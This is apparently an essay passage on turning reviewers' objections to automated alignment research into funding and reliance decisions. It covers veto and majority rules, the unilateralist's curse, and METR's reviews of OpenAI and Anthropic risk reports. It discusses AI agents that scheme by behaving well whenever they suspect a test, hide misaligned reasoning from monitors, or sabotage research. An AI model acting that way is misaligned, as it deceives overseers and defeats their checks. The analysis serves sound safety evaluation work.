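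An experiment can't easily settle how far to trust theoretical arguments. It might help to compare how often such arguments and simple historical trends were right across many past predictions, but either side could still say that AI is an exception.

Some disputes about automated alignment research are easier to test than others. O2 is fairly easy to test on today's tasks, and a supporter and a critic could extend the test to harder tasks. If reviewers find 80% of shared errors in work that takes a day, 65% in work that takes a week and 50% in work that takes a month, the trend supports the critic, even though nobody has tested work that takes a year. The supporter might reply that AI tools would help reviewers keep up, and the pair could test that too.

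O3 is much harder, because a critic may expect a misaligned agent to behave well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose the critic thinks an honest agent would always pass a sabotage test and a scheming one would pass 95% of the time. If she starts with a 50% chance that the agent is scheming, a pass lowers it only to 49%. A failure would convince her that the agent is scheming, but she thinks the chance of a failure is less than 3%. The supporter may regard the same pass as strong evidence of honesty. Before they spend months on the experiment, they would do better to look for a test that the critic thinks a scheming agent would often fail.

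## Turning objections into a decision

A funder or laboratory usually has to act before its reviewers have settled their disagreements. It can accept more open objections for some decisions than for others. The same reviews might justify a decision to fund research on a proposal, but not a decision to rely on it to keep a dangerous system safe.

### Fund, revise or rely

For a funder, rejecting a good idea is usually a worse mistake than funding a bad one. A failed study wastes a grant, but people may still learn something from it, while an idea that nobody funds may never be tested. For a laboratory that wants to rely on a proposal to control a dangerous system, accepting a flawed proposal is far worse than delaying a sound one.

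Let G be the gain if the proposal works and L the loss if it doesn't. Accepting it is worthwhile when the probability that it works is greater than

L / (G + L).

Suppose a funder would gain 19 times as much from a proposal that works as it would lose from one that fails. It should then fund any proposal with more than a 5% chance of working. A laboratory that would lose 99 times as much from a failure as it would gain by avoiding a delay should rely on the proposal only if that chance is above 99%. A reviewer who gives the proposal a 30% chance should therefore support the grant but oppose relying on the proposal, and asking her only whether she "supports the proposal" would hide this difference.

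A proposer can decide whether to revise a plan by comparing the effort a repair takes with the damage it might prevent, without estimating whether the whole plan works. If there is a 10% chance that a sabotage test was in the model's training data, and writing a new test takes a week, the proposer should write one even though the objection is probably wrong. Some repairs still aren't worth making, because answering invalid objections can make a plan longer without making it better.

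### Five rules for the same ten reviewers

The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts also affects which mistakes they make. Suppose ten reviewers read each plan independently. Each has a 25% chance of noticing a fatal flaw if there is one, which is about the rate at which medical reviewers noticed planted errors. Each also has a 5% chance of wrongly seeing a fatal flaw in a sound plan. The remaining numbers are illustrative too:

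- **Average score:** reviewers give 1 out of 10 if they see a fatal flaw and 8 if they don't, and a plan needs an average of 6.
- **Majority:** the panel rejects a plan if at least six reviewers see a fatal flaw.
- **Single champion:** a plan passes if at least one reviewer is enthusiastic enough to champion it, as one in five of those who see no fatal flaw would be.
- **Veto:** one reviewer who sees a fatal flaw is enough to reject the plan.
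- **Checked veto:** somebody investigates each claimed flaw and rejects the plan unless the claim is clearly mistaken. The investigator upholds 99% of correct objections and 30% of incorrect ones.

| Rule | Sound plans rejected | Flawed plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1% | 53% |
| Majority | Almost none | 98% |
| Single champion | 12% | 80% |
| Veto | 40% | 6% |
| Checked veto | 14% | 7% |

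Majority rule almost never rejects a sound plan, but it is nearly useless against a flaw that most reviewers miss. Averaging does somewhat better against such flaws because three very low scores are enough to reject a plan.

The veto has the opposite fault. A sound plan passes only if all ten reviewers avoid a mistake, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty reviewers it falls to 36%, so a laboratory that adds reviewers for safety will also reject more sound plans. These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all ten always made the same judgment, they would be no better than one reviewer, and a veto would reject 5% of sound plans and accept 75% of flawed ones.

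A champion rule is most useful for unusual research. Suppose one proposal gets a 6 from all ten reviewers, and another gets a 9 from three and a 4 from seven. A funder who goes by the average picks the first, 6 to 5.5. Under a champion rule, the second could win, because it has three likely champions and the first may have none. This could partly offset the low scores that reviewers tend to give novel proposals. But the rule also lets a single enthusiast who missed a flaw get a bad plan accepted. That risk is tolerable for a small grant but not for a safeguard on a dangerous system.

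If half of all plans have a fatal flaw, then at the rates above, a plan with two or more objectors has a 90% chance of being flawed, a plan with exactly one has a 37% chance, and a plan with none has a 9% chance. A lone objector is therefore wrong more often than right, but 37% is much too high for a laboratory that needs to be 99% sure. Even approval by all ten reviewers wouldn't be enough.

Checking the objections keeps most of the protection of a veto while rejecting far fewer sound plans. Safety cases treat defeaters in much the same way, with a doubt holding up the argument until somebody resolves it. With equal numbers of sound and flawed plans, an unchecked veto would still be better if accepting a flawed plan were more than about 28 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, which could easily be true of a dangerous system. But a laboratory can usually repair and resubmit a rejected plan,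 which makes a wrong rejection less harmful under either rule.

### The unilateralist's curse

A champion rule can arise by accident when several organisations can each act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse groups whose members all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether an initiative would help. If each acts on their own judgment, the initiative goes ahead whenever the most optimistic member favours it.

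In their model, each member's estimate is the initiative's true value plus an independent random error. If the true value is negative and each member has probability p of mistakenly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, one person acting alone would make the mistake about 16% of the time, and a group of five would make it about 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two wild rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

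A veto produces the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides. On the UN Security Council, for example, any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. The 40% of sound plans that fail under a ten-person veto show the same effect.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. One is for the group to share its evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although people may still disagree afterwards. Another is for each member to allow for being the outlier, by asking what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a member of a group of two should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and in a group of four the threshold rises to 1. A reviewer with a veto can similarly ask how likely her objection is to be correct if the other nine reviewers see no problem.

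The third remedy is to leave the decision to the group, for example by majority vote, while continuing to disagree in private. A majority vote follows the median estimate, so one extreme opinion can't determine the result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference the following year.

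These remedies suit the model because its members differ only through random error. Members of a safety panel can also differ in what they know. If only one reviewer knows that a test was in the training data, a majority vote would discard that information. The panel therefore has to share evidence before it votes.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss the objection that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. For instance, most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against Daniel Ellsberg leaking them. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that a vote could include outsiders as well as the people able to act. They also accept that the curse may do some good where it offsets other pressures against acting alone.

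If ten funders separately consider a grant that might speed up dangerous capabilities, the one who most underestimates the danger may pay for it. Before funding such a project, a funder should ask whether others turned it down and why. A rejection is evidence of danger if the work seemed harmful, but not if the money had run out. Most small alignment experiments don't raise this problem, because a failed one harms nobody outside the project.

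### How OpenAI answered its reviewers

A company that publishes a model's weights, the parameters that anyone can then download and run, also makes a decision for everyone else. After OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it could not withdraw them or add safeguards to other people's copies. Before the release, it tested whether malicious users could modify the larger model to make it dangerous, and asked outside reviewers to criticise the tests.

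METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI said it had incorporated nine and gave METR its reasons for not adopting the others. By METR's count, OpenAI had implemented eight, including five of the six urgent ones. METR counted the sixth as only partly addressed, which may explain why the two counts differ.

That sixth recommendation asked OpenAI to set out clear criteria for deciding that a model has dangerous capabilities. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgment from test results, threat models and safeguards. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore could not tell which test results OpenAI would have considered dangerous.

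OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers all the reviewers, including METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and Daniel Kang. It reports that OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled highly urgent. These totals don't fit METR's account. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made only five, but they would have had to make six of the urgent ones. Someone must have counted or labelled the recommendations differently. A shared list, with the reviewer's own verdict on each response, would have prevented the discrepancy.

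OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent recommendations. It had already done part of one and expected little from doing the rest. It thought another would produce little useful information. The third was to drop the biology benchmark ProtocolQA from its criteria because it covered the real risk imperfectly. OpenAI kept the benchmark because no other test provided the same safety signal. METR also considered ProtocolQA especially important, and OpenAI carried out the extra checks METR had requested on it.

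The share of recommendations adopted is weak evidence of whether the release was safe. OpenAI's guidelines limited reviewers to recommending changes it could make in 14 business days, so objections that needed longer repairs were out of scope. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights at all. The review helped OpenAI revise its tests, but it was not an independent judgment on the release. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI before publication. OpenAI asked for one substantive cut, a reference to a confidential draft, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

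### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a decision about reliance. Anthropic argued in these reports that the risk from particular models was very low, and METR assessed the arguments claim by claim. It graded each issue by its effect on the main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, and a significant one made some claim meaningfully less certain. A critical issue, which is close to a fatal objection, was serious enough for METR to reject the conclusion.

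| Subject of Anthropic's report | METR's verdict | Main disagreement | Limits of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Agreed that the risk was very low | The models might recognise tests, or hide misaligned reasoning | METR interviewed only one employee and could not verify some figures |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Tests may have missed misbehaviour, and there was little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities | Anthropic could veto publication |
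| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate | The case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees | Anthropic could veto publication |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how much a reviewer can gain from asking follow-up questions. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Over the whole review, significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine.

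In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests. Revisions to the report removed two significant issues and six minor ones, but this concern remained.

The third review raised the most serious doubts. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five people initially gave a higher answer, but four agreed that it was unlikely after Anthropic contacted them. METR (2026) points out that Anthropic's report counted the fifth as a no, although that person never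 answered the question directly.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why METR accepted the risk report's conclusion despite its objections. METR had found no sign in its own tests that the model could automate research, and people had used the model publicly for months without any credible reports of it doing so. Without this outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have graded some issues as critical. A decision made before release can't draw on months of public use, so an objection that is tolerable after release may be serious enough beforehand to reject the conclusion.

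METR found no critical issues in any of the three reviews. This could mean the risk was very low, but three reviews of one company are little evidence about what would happen if METR did find a critical issue. Anthropic's power to block publication of the two 2026 reviews would matter most in that case. Anthropic made no redactions to the review of automated research, and METR rephrased only one minor issue in the sabotage review.

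A favourable review also goes out of date. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has since raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and its best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between stronger and weaker models.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier outside evaluations.

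### Auditors under the White House accord

More outside reviews are coming. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that followed in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by that January date to review its compliance.

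The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and none of its deadlines requires a company to act on their findings, so an auditor could report a fatal objection and the company could still release the model. The companies would need to add a rule, such as one that bars release until someone outside the development team has resolved every objection the auditor calls critical.

The choice of auditor matters too, since a company could hire a lenient one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The author has a commercial interest in such rules, but the problem is real. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies not to make payment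 depend on an evaluator's findings, to use several evaluators, and to let them publish how their conclusions differ. Publishing these differences would preserve a lone objection that a joint report might leave out.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. This access should remove some earlier limits on what METR could check, although Anthropic still decides whether to act on the results.

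### A decision on automated alignment research

The four objections to automating alignment research can lead to different answers for different decisions. Suppose a funder is considering a one-year study in which AI agents do alignment research and people check it. Later, a laboratory must decide whether to use such research as its main evidence that a more capable model is safe to run with access to the laboratory's servers.

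| Objection | When funding the study | Possible repair | What to test first | When relying on the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1: people cannot judge the research | Not fatal, because the study can measure this | Begin with work that experiments can check | Whether reviewers reject papers with known faults | Fatal if the safety argument depends on work nobody can judge |
| O2: the agents share errors | Not fatal | Have people and other companies' models repeat the key results | Whether reviewers notice one false assumption behind several papers | Fatal if one unchecked assumption supports all the evidence |
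| O3: the agents are misaligned | Not fatal if the agents are weak and well contained | Restrict their access and monitor all their work | Whether monitors catch planted sabotage | Fatal unless something else would catch or prevent sabotage |
| O4: the work comes too late or speeds up capabilities | Could be fatal | Pay for better checking instead of stronger agents | No quick experiment, so use forecasts | Mostly irrelevant, because the research already exists |

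O4 matters most to the funder, because the grant may be wasted if useful agents will arrive too late. It matters least to the laboratory, because once the research exists, its timing doesn't affect whether its conclusions are correct. The other three objections become more serious when the laboratory wants to rely on the research. A single severity score for each objection would therefore mislead the funder, the laboratory, or both.

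In its comments on Opus 4.6, METR advised Anthropic to use several different AI models for important reviews, ideally with human checks, which is also a good fix for O2. It recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly 100% of the model's coding work, up from 10%, which would help with O3. It also warned that AI could greatly speed up AI progress even if humans still chose the direction of the research. The second half of O4 could therefore come true before the agents are good enough to do alignment research unaided.

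The following numbers are invented. Suppose the funder thinks that O1 has a 50% chance of defeating the whole plan, O2 50%, O3 30% and O4 40%, and that these chances are independent. The plan then works with probability

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 10.5%.

That is above the 5% needed for the grant in the earlier example, so the funder should pay for the study. A more pessimistic funder, who assigns the four objections probabilities of 70%, 70%, 50% and 50%, gets about 2% and should refuse.

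Both funders have a reason to test O1 first, because the result could change either funder's decision. If reviewers reject most of the faulty papers, the pessimist might lower their estimate for O1 from 70% to 20%, which raises the plan's chance of working to 6%, enough to fund it. If reviewers approve most of the faulty papers, the optimist might raise their estimate from 50% to 90%, which lowers the plan's chance to about 2%. They could pay for this small test together without first agreeing about the rest of the plan.

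Suppose the study goes ahead and the results are good. The laboratory now gives O1 a 5% chance of undermining the research, O2 10% and O3 20%, and O4 no longer matters. O3 is now the highest of the three, because a misaligned agent might behave well whenever it recognises a test, which makes good results less reassuring. The chance that the research is sound is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 68%.

This would be an excellent result for a research project, but it is far below the 99% the laboratory needs. To reach 99% with three equally likely problems, the laboratory would have to reduce the probability of each to about 0.3%, and a few more experiments are unlikely to achieve that.

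A second safeguard would help more. Suppose the laboratory adds containment that would prevent a disaster in 95% of the cases where the research is wrong. The chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 98.4%, which is still too low. The laboratory could also reduce the possible damage by running the new model without access to the laboratory's servers. If a failure would then be 20 times as bad as a delay, instead of 99 times, the laboratory needs only about a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, so it can go ahead with both measures in place. But the calculation doesn't hold if the same agents designed the containment, because O2 would then apply to it as well.

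If a reviewer reports a possible fatal flaw the day before the launch, the laboratory should wait until somebody has checked it, even if everyone else has approved the plan. It should also reopen the decision whenever it replaces the research agents with more capable ones, because its 20% figure for O3 came from tests of the old agents.
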